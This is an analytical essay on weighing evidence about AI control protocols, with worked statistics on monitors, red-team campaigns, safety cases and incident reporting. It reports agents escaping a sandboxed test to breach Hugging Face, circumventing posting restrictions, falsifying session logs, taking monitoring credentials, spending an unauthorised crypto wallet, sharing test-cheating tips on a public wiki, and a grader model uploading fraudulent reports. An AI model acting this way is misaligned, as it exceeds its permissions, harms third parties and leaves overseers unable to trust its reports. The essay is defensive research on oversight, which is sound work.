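A company can look for unfamiliar failures by giving a new model to a few people and watching it closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Limited internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. For example, during an internal benchmark run, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results on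 a public website. Earlier models had given up on that step.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported that it had seen no serious circumvention.

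This is good evidence for releasing a model in stages, since the failures were discovered while few people were using it. The replay is weaker evidence that the new safeguards are adequate. OpenAI could replay only the misbehaviour it had noticed, and it had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. It also doesn't report how many cases it replayed or what share the safeguards caught. The apparent lack of incidents in the following weeks depends partly on how well the new monitor detects misbehaviour.

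OpenAI adds that the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in the replay, partly by chance and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A tester has to leave runs without misbehaviour out of the miss rate. If a model misbehaves in 25 of 40 replays and the safeguards catch 20 of those 25, the miss rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%. Dividing by all 40 would give 12.5%, which is too low because it counts 15 replays in which there was nothing to catch.

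The length of the trial period should depend on how rare a failure the company wants to find. The company needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions. Fifty employees who each run 20 sessions a week would reach that number in three weeks.

### From the first alert to a full response

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that its agents might have broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the breach gives this timeline:

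| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system. They take it offline and begin partial repairs |
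| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A third alert leads to a full investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins containment |

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in and 22 days before the full investigation, but the protocol still failed because the tests continued. An evaluation that scored only alarms would have counted the alert as a success. Biringer and Danneels's stricter rule, which requires someone to judge the alarm valid first, might have done the same, since the responders correctly identified where the activity came from.

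OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. The report argues that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but OpenAI's existing tools had raised two alerts before the break-in.

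The company therefore has to measure the response separately. If its monitor flags 95% of attempts, reviewers recognise 90% of those, and staff halt the agent in time in 70% of the recognised cases, the protocol prevents about 60% of attempts. Raising the monitor's rate to 100% would raise this to only 63%, while halting every recognised attempt in time would raise it to about 86%. The company can measure all three steps by letting some seeded cases run until someone decides whether to halt the agent, and recording when each step happens.

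One breach is not enough to show that OpenAI's on-call staff used poor judgement. They may have handled hundreds of similar alerts that came to nothing, and a rule that stopped every test after every alert could have halted most of the company's research. To judge the rule they followed, an investigator would need a sample of the alerts that staff decided not to act on, including those where that decision was right.

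Outside investigators did examine part of the incident, spending six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 records of agents' sessions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). To check that the records were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the session that produced it. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Any company with two records of the same events could use this check.

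However, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the sessions. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but could not rule out subtler ones. This is a serious change for anyone who relies on such records, because no agent had tampered effectively with its logs in METR's 44 incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In October METR advised companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. At a minimum, agents should not be able to write to the system that stores the logs.

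The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the records, because there were far too many for three people to read. They caught several of its errors and expect that others remain. The model they used was one of the two involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions with the investigators, and those questions did not cover how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The timeline above therefore rests on OpenAI's own account. Nolan quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who argues that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, and the computer scientist David Krueger, who points out that groups such as METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for more than it got, with requests that include running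 the models involved, seeing complete records and interviewing staff. It also reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it and disclosed the attack. Other victims may not notice an attack or may have no reason to report it. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers uncovered this from more than 15,000 edits to the site. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

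Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives OpenAI's explanation that it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already described, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such things. This defence is reasonable if disclosure is meant to tell researchers what kinds of misbehaviour exist, because another example of a known kind adds little. It is weak for anyone trying to learn how common the misbehaviour is, since a count that omits repeats will always be too low.

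Outsiders can find some of the missing cases. Two days after its report on the wiki, Fortune (2026) described traces of the agents on other websites. For example, a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single address. The article concluded that such behaviour was more widespread than people had believed. But this method finds only agents that leave public traces, so it would miss an agent that copied files inside its own company.

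The law requires developers to disclose only some incidents. According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fall into either category.

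On September 16, OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. By mid-October, its page listed 19 cases. Forlini notes that the earliest dates from January and the latest from October 6, and that most happened in May or June but came to light months later. In one case, on June 26, an agent under test spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this in September.

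The cluster in May and June could mean that OpenAI's agents behaved unusually badly in those months, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face breach. Since then, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it may find more incidents even if fewer occur. It also can't rely on a single AI model to count them, because in the October case a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

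Late discovery also makes recent months look safer than they were. Suppose that by early October the company knows of three incidents from September, and that in the past it discovered only 30% of incidents within a month. The best estimate for September is then 10. If the company knows of 10 incidents from June, a chart of known incidents would show a 70% fall from June to September, even though September may have been just as bad.

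## Weighing the three kinds of evidence together

Late discovery distorts a company's incident records. Simulated tests avoid this problem because the tester knows about every attempt from the start, but they have other faults, as do red-team exercises. The table compares the three kinds of evidence.

| | Simulated tests | Red-team exercises | Deployment evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Good for ordinary work, doubtful for attacks | Often the real system, but with artificial rules | The real system in real use |
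| Control over conditions | High | Moderate, because the team chooses its own attacks | Low, except for seeded cases |
| Strength of the adversary | Depends on the attacks the testers wrote and the agent's effort | As strong as the people or models on the team | Unknown, and there may be no adversary at all |
| Coverage of rare events | Good for events that the testers thought of | Good for finding unusual weaknesses, poor for measuring how often they matter | Poor, unless there are many sessions and somebody notices the event |
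| Speed of going out of date | Fast, but a rerun may take only days | Fast, and a repeat takes weeks | New records arrive daily, but they describe past models and past use |

### The best evidence depends on the claim

Which of the three kinds of evidence is most valid depends on the claim. Suppose the company claims that its new monitor misses fewer thefts than the old one. Simulated tests are the best evidence for this, because the company can run both monitors on the same few thousand attempts. Three or four red-team campaigns would be too few to compare the monitors, and a month of live use might contain no thefts.

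A red-team exercise is the best evidence for the claim that a skilled attacker who has read the monitor's instructions can't get records out within three weeks, because it tests this directly. Simulated tests come second, since they mostly repeat known attacks. Deployment evidence comes last, because a year without incidents may only mean that no skilled attacker tried.

Live use provides the best evidence for the claim that the company delays at most 0.5% of harmless sessions. One month of it yields almost 200,000 harmless sessions, enough to measure a rate of 0.5% to within about 0.03 percentage points. Replaying old sessions is second best, but it can be used to forecast the rate before launch. A red team's results have almost no bearing on this claim.

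### How a safety case joins the evidence

The company's full security claim covers thefts, reviewing time and delays, so no single kind of evidence can support all of it. The usual way to combine different kinds is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to AI. The assessor checks the argument's logic, judges how far to trust each piece of evidence, and works out how much confidence to place in the main claim.

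The company might divide its claim that at most 10% of thefts will succeed into four smaller claims:

1. The monitor flags at least 95% of thefts by each known route. (Evidence: simulated tests.)
2. Reviewers recognise at least 95% of the flagged thefts and stop them in time. (Evidence: seeded cases in live use.)
3. No other route works more than 10% of the time. (Evidence: red-team exercises.)
4. Agents can't switch off the monitor or alter its logs. (Evidence: red-team exercises and checks of live records.)

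If the claims about the monitor and the reviewers are true, the protocol stops at least 95% × 95%, or about 90%, of thefts by known routes, which just meets the target. But the main claim needs all four claims to be true. If the company is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 81% sure of all four when the doubts are independent, and could be as little as 80% sure when they are not. Four pieces of evidence for different claims are therefore much weaker support than four for the same claim.

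A safety case also has to address doubts, which specialists call defeaters. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, treats confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as the assessor eliminates reasons for doubt. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason the claim can't be true, such as a new attack route that works half the time. An *undermining* defeater is a reason the evidence may be wrong. If the company discovers that its scoring program ignores compressed files, it can no longer trust its simulated miss rate, but the monitor may still be as good as the company thought. The company should repair the protocol after a rebutting defeater, but after an undermining one it should repair the test and run it again.

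### Agreement counts for less when the evidence shares an assumption

Combining evidence is like combining monitors. If two monitors each miss 10% of thefts, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. But if the second monitor misses four fifths of the thefts that the first one misses, together they miss 8%, hardly better than one monitor alone. A monitor that missed 30% of thefts would be a better second monitor if its misses were independent of the first's, because the pair would then miss only 3%. The company can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same simulated thefts and counting how many of the first monitor's misses the second one catches.

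Now suppose the company thinks its simulated tests and its audit of live sessions each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If these risks were independent, there would be only a 1% chance that both are misleading. But the company uses the same AI model to recognise thefts in both. If there is an 8% chance that this model overlooks well-hidden thefts, there is at least an 8% chance that both results are misleading.

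*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) mathematically analyzes two arguments for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The first is that the software passed thousands of tests, which assumes that the checker (the program or person that decides whether each output was right) is reliable. The second is a proof that the software meets its specification, which assumes that the specification is correct.

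In one of their examples, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a big improvement, but multiplying the doubts would have suggested 1.4%. Combining arguments helps less when their assumptions tend to fail together. In another example, the specification and the checker each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and a 10% chance of both being wrong, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The tests alone leave a doubt of 7.4%, and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2%.

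Adding a favourable result can even lower confidence. In a third example, the tests alone raise confidence from 80% to 99.96% and the proof alone raises it to 96.6%, but together they raise it only to 96.7%. This happens because Littlewood and Wright assume that software always passes a check against a wrong specification, so passing is also a sign that the specification may be wrong. If it is wrong, the checker is probably wrong too, and the clean tests are weak evidence. A second monitor can't backfire like this if an alarm from either one is enough to stop a theft.

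A long run of clean tests can also lower confidence by itself. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the chance that the checker is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright found these odd cases by searching for them, and they leave open whether real experts would hold such beliefs. But the reasoning is sound, and it gives a company another reason to use positive controls. If the scoring program has just recognised a known theft, a clean result is much less likely to be due to a fault in that program.

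The agent itself can be the shared weakness. Kaur points out that if a model follows one strategy whenever it infers it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could do well in both a simulation and a closely watched trial with a few users. The company should therefore include some evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's choices, such as a human red team or seeded cases that a person wrote.

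### How regulators combine evidence about driverless cars

Regulators have written a similar combination of evidence into rules for driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the rules on June 24, 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and in real-world trials, show that their test tools are credible, and keep reporting on performance once the cars are in use.

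The UN method has five pillars: simulation, track tests, open-road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's processes and design, and monitoring in service. DGITM's *The use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a guide from a directorate of the French transport ministry, explains why no single pillar is enough. Simulation covers many situations cheaply but is less realistic. Track tests use the real car and are repeatable, but they are slow and use dummies in place of pedestrians. Road tests are the most realistic, but testers can't control them well, and they may put the public at risk. DGITM would use them only where no other method is possible or representative.

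Evidence from one pillar can also help correct another. Testers can run the same scenario in simulation and on the track, then adjust the simulation if the car behaves differently. Road tests and accident reports add unforeseen situations to a library of scenarios for later tests. DGITM recommends randomizing the details of each scenario so that manufacturers can't tune their cars to a known set of tests.

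An AI company could copy most of this. It could run some attacks both in its simulation and on its real servers, using fake records, and compare the results. It could also hire an auditor to judge whether the evidence as a whole covers the claim, because separate teams running the tests can easily forget to check this.

But the UN method has no equivalent of a red team. Its scenarios include reckless driving, such as going the wrong way down a road, but other drivers don't study a car to find out what it fails to detect.

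The draft rules for autonomous vehicles set no numerical limit on crashes. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the centre of the rules. In it, the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative similarly said that the drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach lets countries with different legal systems use the same rules, but two regulators could read the same safety case and disagree. The rules do require the system to drive as well as a competent human, which gives regulators a standard of comparison. Control protocols have no such familiar standard, so their safety cases need explicit numbers more.

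### How METR weighed its evidence

METR had to combine very different kinds of evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. It asked whether agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR used different evidence for each part of the question:

| Part of the question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
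| Means | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, companies' accounts of how they used agents, public reports of what agents had done |
| Motive | Real incidents, incidents of cheating in METR's own tests, the incentives that training created, companies' red-teaming, experiments on deliberately misaligned models |
| Opportunity | METR's exercise inside Anthropic, companies' accounts of their monitoring, facts about how the models work, tests of what models can do without written reasoning |

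METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down. The second, reassuring finding is an inability argument, an argument that a system can't cause a particular harm. It doesn't depend on knowing the agents' intentions, but it may not hold for a more capable model.

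In assessing motive, METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or on propensity benchmarks, which measure how often a model chooses to misbehave in invented situations. One such benchmark, PropensityBench, which Scale AI helped to develop, puts an agent under pressure by offering a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. Scale AI reports that agents behave much less safely under this pressure. By giving a dangerous tool a harmless name, the testers also found that many models were avoiding suspicious words rather than harmful consequences.

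There is a good case for METR's choice. A model that recognises an artificial test may not behave as it would in deployment. METR (2025) had already judged that a risk report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 might be overconfident about the model's propensities, partly because of evaluation awareness. A benchmark in which the safe method always fails also can't show how often agents face that situation in real use. METR already had more direct evidence that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, so another invented example would have added little.

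The case against METR's choice is stronger for harms that nobody has yet seen. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, but an agent that did this competently would be unlikely to appear in a collection of known incidents. Artificial scenarios may therefore be the only early warning. Benchmarks also allow fair comparisons between models. If a new model misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 invented situations and its predecessor misbehaved in 20 of the same 1,000, the company learns that the new model misbehaved twice as often in the same situations, which a collection of incidents couldn't show.

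On balance, METR was right to give these tests little weight when it assessed agents already in use. A company deciding whether to adopt a new model should give them more weight, especially if the new model scores worse. A model that tries to look safe has no reason to fail a test it recognises, so a bad score is usually more informative than a good one.

METR's evidence about opportunity also depends on the assumption that models have to write down their reasoning when a task is hard. Both its general confidence in monitoring and its interpretation of the exercise inside Anthropic rely on this assumption.

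Much of the other evidence came from the companies, which could redact it or leave the project without public notice. METR acknowledges that it had a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, but agreement among the companies' accounts is weaker evidence than agreement among outside measurements would be.

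### A conflict between the three kinds of evidence

Suppose the invented company has three results that bear on its claim that at most 10% of thefts will succeed:

- In simulated tests, the protocol caught all 590 thefts, 59 from each of ten families.
- In three independent red-team campaigns, two teams failed. The third got fake customer records out by putting them in error reports, which the company's software sends automatically to an outside supplier.
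- Reviewers read 2,000 random sessions from the past month and found no thefts.

The company's three results come from different tests, so a manager can't weigh them by counting two good results against one bad one, or by noting that one success in almost 600 attempts is well below 10%. When failures are common, a clean test can outweigh a single failure, but that comparison is between two possible results of the same test.

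The audit adds the least, because reviewers who read 1% of sessions would probably have missed a handful of thefts.

The simulated tests are strong evidence about the ten families, but none of the 590 thefts used error reports. The company had assumed that the ten families covered every practical route out of its systems. The third red team showed that this was wrong, which undermines any conclusion from these tests about an agent that chooses its own route.

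The two failed campaigns are also less reassuring than they first appeared. All three teams faced the same weakness, and two missed it. If each campaign has a one-in-three chance of finding such a weakness, three campaigns will all miss it about 30% of the time. The one-in-three chance is itself a guess, because one success in three campaigns is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

The company can still claim that its protocol misses less than 5% of thefts in each of the ten families, if its tests included positive controls and the attacking agent made a full effort. It must withdraw the broader claim that an agent will succeed in at most 10% of its attempts, because the evidence for that claim is no longer good enough. The red team hasn't proved the claim false, since its attack may rarely work. The company's claim about delays to harmless sessions is unaffected.

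The next test should repeat the error-report attack 30 times in the simulation, using an AI agent with only the access that real agents have. If 12 attempts succeed, the true success rate is at least 25%, at 95% confidence, and the broader claim is false. If none succeed, the upper confidence bound for this route is 9.5%, and the company would still need a new red-team campaign to look for other routes before it restored the broader claim. Running another 590 thefts from the old families would be easier but wouldn't help settle the question.

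In the meantime, the company should hold error reports for approval and search the past year's reports for customer records. The search would cover every report, so it would be much better evidence than the audit of 1% of sessions about whether an agent has already used this route.

### When evidence expires

Evidence about a protocol reflects the model, safeguards and working conditions at the time of the test, so the company should record which of these each result depends on. METR (2026) did something similar in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it tied to particular versions of the document and promised to update publicly if later changes materially affected its opinions.

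The rules for driverless cars also require a manufacturer to describe the roads, places, weather and traffic in which its system will operate, and its safety case applies only to those conditions. An AI company could similarly list the tools, data and kinds of work that its tests covered. The table suggests what the company should do when something changes.

| Change | Evidence to withdraw until someone retests | Evidence that may still hold |
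|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Miss rates, checks of the agent's effort, failed attacks by the old model | Tests of restrictions that don't depend on the model, such as blocked network addresses |
| Written reasoning that reveals less | Every result from a monitor that reads the reasoning | Results from monitors that read only actions |
| A new monitor or alarm threshold | The protocol's miss rate and false-alarm rate | Tests of backups and of access limits |
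| A new tool or account | Any claim to have covered all the routes | Results for old routes, if the tool doesn't provide a way around a safeguard |
| A new kind of work | Average miss rates, forecasts of false alarms | Miss rates for kinds of work that haven't changed |
| A leak of the monitor's instructions | Results for agents that hadn't read them | Results for agents that had |

Some of these changes happen gradually. METR's confidence in monitoring also depended on companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained models' reasoning to look legible. OpenAI's later Astra model reveals less in its reasoning than its predecessor. A company that relies on readable reasoning should therefore test it regularly, even if nobody has announced a change.

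Heavier use can also make a result obsolete. If sessions double, alarms will too, and reviewers who were already at capacity will leave about half of the flagged thefts unread. A company that retested only when it changed its model would still be reporting the old miss rate.

Evidence of a weakness should not expire automatically. A new model may make an old attack harder or easier, but it doesn't close the route the attack used. The company should keep the error-report weakness on its list until someone has retested it, even if it has since replaced both the model and the monitor.

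## Reporting results and comparing them

Suppose the invented company reports that agents beat its protocol in 2% of simulated trials, and a rival reports 8% for its own protocol. The company gives the agent one attempt per trial, while the rival gives it ten and records a success if any of them works. If every attempt is independent and equally likely to work, the rival's 8% per trial is about 0.8% per attempt, so the rival has the better protocol. A customer who saw only the two reported rates would probably prefer the company's.

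Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must do so accurately. Their example for the first condition is that medical researchers would not judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate.

### One attempt or many

Published research contains the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. Its researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the first method and scored the most harmful-looking one, but generated only one answer with the second. An attack that works on 1% of tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392), so the extra tries alone could explain the gap.

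Repeating a plain request many times is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 chat model 160 requests, 50 times each, with no special wording, using a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 more elaborate methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, though with a different scorer. A red team that reports a new attack should therefore show that the attack beats a plain request repeated as many times.

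The customer's conversion from 8% to 0.8% may also be wrong. Suppose each of the rival's trials repeats one theft ten times, and 8% of the thefts work every time while the rest never do. The rate per attempt is then also 8%, four times the company's. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the answers became more random. To find the rival's actual rate per attempt, the customer needs the result of every attempt, which the rival can supply only if it kept detailed records.

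### How scoring errors create false differences

Most testers use a program or an AI model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which such a scorer makes two equally vulnerable systems look different:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the scorer counts as successes | 76% | 90% |
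| Failed attacks that the scorer counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Anyone who checked only the scorer's overall accuracy would find it equally good on both systems and conclude that B is easier to attack. Let *a* be the true success rate, *r* the share of successful attacks that the scorer recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

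reported rate = *ra* + *f*(1 − *a*), so *a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For system B, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives the true rate of 50%. To estimate *r* and *f*, people have to score a separate sample of attempts by hand for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who noticed that their automatic scorers often misclassified a safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that error with other models. A company comparing an old agent with a new one could have the same problem if the two describe their actions differently.

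Failed thefts wrongly scored as successes distort the results most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attempted thefts succeed, and the scorer recognises 90% of those but also counts 2% of the failures as successes, the reported rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the recorded successes are false. The company can remove these errors by having a person check every recorded success, since there will be few. That check won't find the successful thefts that the scorer missed.

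Even with perfect scoring, a test is misleading if some of its attacks aren't actually violations. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The study that used the set had concluded that OpenAI's models were especially easy to attack on this subject. Similarly, if a third of the company's simulated thefts send records to an approved payment processor, a monitor that correctly doesn't flag them will appear to miss a third of all thefts.

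Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teams that only want to find weaknesses. The company should repair the error-report route whether the attack works 5% or 50% of the time.

### A reporting form

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a red-team test that found nothing, completed once for each kind of harm and each model. Its main fields suit control protocols, but it has none for scoring errors, false alarms or the reviewers' time. The form below keeps the essentials and adds fields for those three. The company has filled it in for its simulated thefts.

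| Field | Why readers need it | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The test must be able to refute it | The protocol misses less than 6% of single-session thefts of customer records in each of ten named families |
| Conditions | The result may not hold for another model, monitor or adversary | Current model and monitor, November 2026. The agent had read the monitor's instructions. The claim lapses if the model, monitor or tools change |
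| Trial unit | A session and a campaign are not interchangeable | One session with one attempt |
| Counts | Readers can recompute the rates | 0 misses in 590 trials, 59 per family, each starting from a different stored session |
| Attacker's budget | More time or more tries can raise the success rate | Up to two hours, no second try |
| Reviewers' budget | An alarm that nobody reads may stop nothing | Four minutes per alarm. Reviewers read 2,360 alarms, of which one in four was a theft |
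| Scoring errors | The scorer may have overlooked successful thefts | The scoring program recognised 57 of 60 known thefts |
| Upper confidence bound | No misses in the test doesn't mean a miss rate of zero | Just under 5% per family, or 5.7% after allowing for scoring errors |
| Positive control | A weak attacker makes any protocol look good | The agent stole records through a deliberate gap in 47 of 50 sessions. A copy trained to attack did so in 48 |
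| False-alarm rate | A monitor that flags everything misses nothing | 984 of about 200,000 live sessions last month, or 0.5% |
| Other results | The company may have reported only its best test | One of three red-team campaigns got fake records out through error reports |
| Limits of coverage | Readers may apply the result too widely | No tests of error reports, thefts spread over several sessions, or sabotage |

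Filling in the form changed the company's claim. With 59 clean attempts in each family, it had expected to report a miss rate below 5%. But the scoring program failed to detect 3 of 60 known thefts, so at 95% confidence it may detect as few as 88% of thefts. Dividing the original bound of just under 5% by 0.88 raises it to about 5.7%. Because this figure combines two 95% bounds, the overall confidence could be as low as 90%. Eight more clean attempts per family would have brought the figure back to 5%, so it is worth completing a draft of the form before the test.

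The entry on reviewers should also make readers cautious. In the test, one alarm in four came from a theft, compared with about one in 112 in the earlier example of live use. Reviewers probably read more carefully when they keep finding thefts, so they may miss more of them in live use.

A company would usually fill in a separate form for its red-team exercise, because each trial in that exercise is a campaign. The form should include how often the team beats a protocol with a known weakness and an upper limit on how often it beats a sound one.

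Few developers come close to this standard. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one measured outcome with an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm. None of the nine documents described how strongly the results of related trials tended to agree. Developers could usually report these numbers without new experiments, because they already have most of them when they finish a test.

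Using the same form doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the rival's ten families of theft are harder than the company's, identical counts would make the two protocols look equally secure when the rival's is better. The two companies could run each other's attacks, or an outside body could keep a private set and run it against both protocols. Kaur recommends private sets mainly because developers eventually learn to pass public tests.

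### Forecasts that outsiders can score

A company can make its figures more credible by registering forecasts of some of them before release and scoring the forecasts afterwards, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. Each forecast needs a quantity, a period and a range. For example, it might forecast with 80% confidence that its monitor will flag between 700 and 1,400 harmless sessions in the 30 days after it adopts a new model. A month later, it would publish the actual number next to the forecast and the previous month's figure.

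Once a company has made enough forecasts, ranges are harder to fudge than single numbers. If it has made 20 forecasts with 80% confidence, about 16 of the ranges should contain the real figure. If only 10 do, and the forecasts are independent, the company is overconfident, because accurate ranges would miss that often less than 1% of the time. Readers should then widen the ranges on its other forecasts. But forecasts for the same month tend to go wrong together, so readers need several months of forecasts before they can draw that conclusion.

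If publishing a forecast would reveal too much about the protocol, the company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast file, a short code that would change if anyone edited a single character, and release the file after the forecast period ends. It should also number its forecasts, so that readers can tell if it registers 20 and later reveals only the 12 that came true.

### What an incident report should contain

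Unlike the company's forecasts, incident reports describe what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agrents' incidents into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers trained the agent and built the software around it. *Contextual factors* include the task, the tools and the information that the agent came across. *Cognitive errors* are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out a choice. The term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

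Suppose a real agent sent customer records to the supplier inside an error report. The software may have attached every open file automatically (a system factor). The agent may have had database access that its task did not require (a contextual factor). Or it may have failed to recognise that the report would leave the company (a cognitive error). Each explanation suggests a different fix. The framework counts pursuing an undesirable goal as a cognitive error, so it would put deliberate theft in the same category as failing to recognise where the report was going. The company should therefore state separately whether it found any evidence of intent.

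Investigators need information that often isn't public to tell these causes apart. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what developers should put in a report from what they should keep in case an investigator asks. The first three rows below follow their recommendations, and the last is an addition for control protocols.

| | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts without personal data | Every input and output of the model and the software around it, including written reasoning, with times |
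| The system | The exact model and version, and non-sensitive settings needed to repeat the session | Records of training and recent changes, and a way to run the same version again |
| Tools | What each tool is, which version, what it lets the agent do and what access it needs | Each call and response, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |
| The protocol's response | When the harm began, when an alarm sounded, when a person read it and when the agent stopped | Alerts that staff dismissed, with their reasons |

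The added row matters because an agent's logs may record what it did but not why nobody stopped it. OpenAI's tools raised two alerts before the Hugging Face break-in, but the alerts did not prevent it. A report based only on the agents' sessions would have left out this failure, which is the most useful lesson for anyone designing a protocol.

Ezell and colleagues use a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to show why reports need detail. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices describe what could happen but not how the model interpreted the instructions or how its filters worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix addresses the cause.

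None of this is possible if the company has deleted the logs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its policies. They recommend a similar system, with longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious. Thirty days would be too short for a company's own agents, since OpenAI took until August or September to discover three incidents from June. A year would be safer, and keeping logs that long raises fewer privacy concerns when the sessions are the company's own work.

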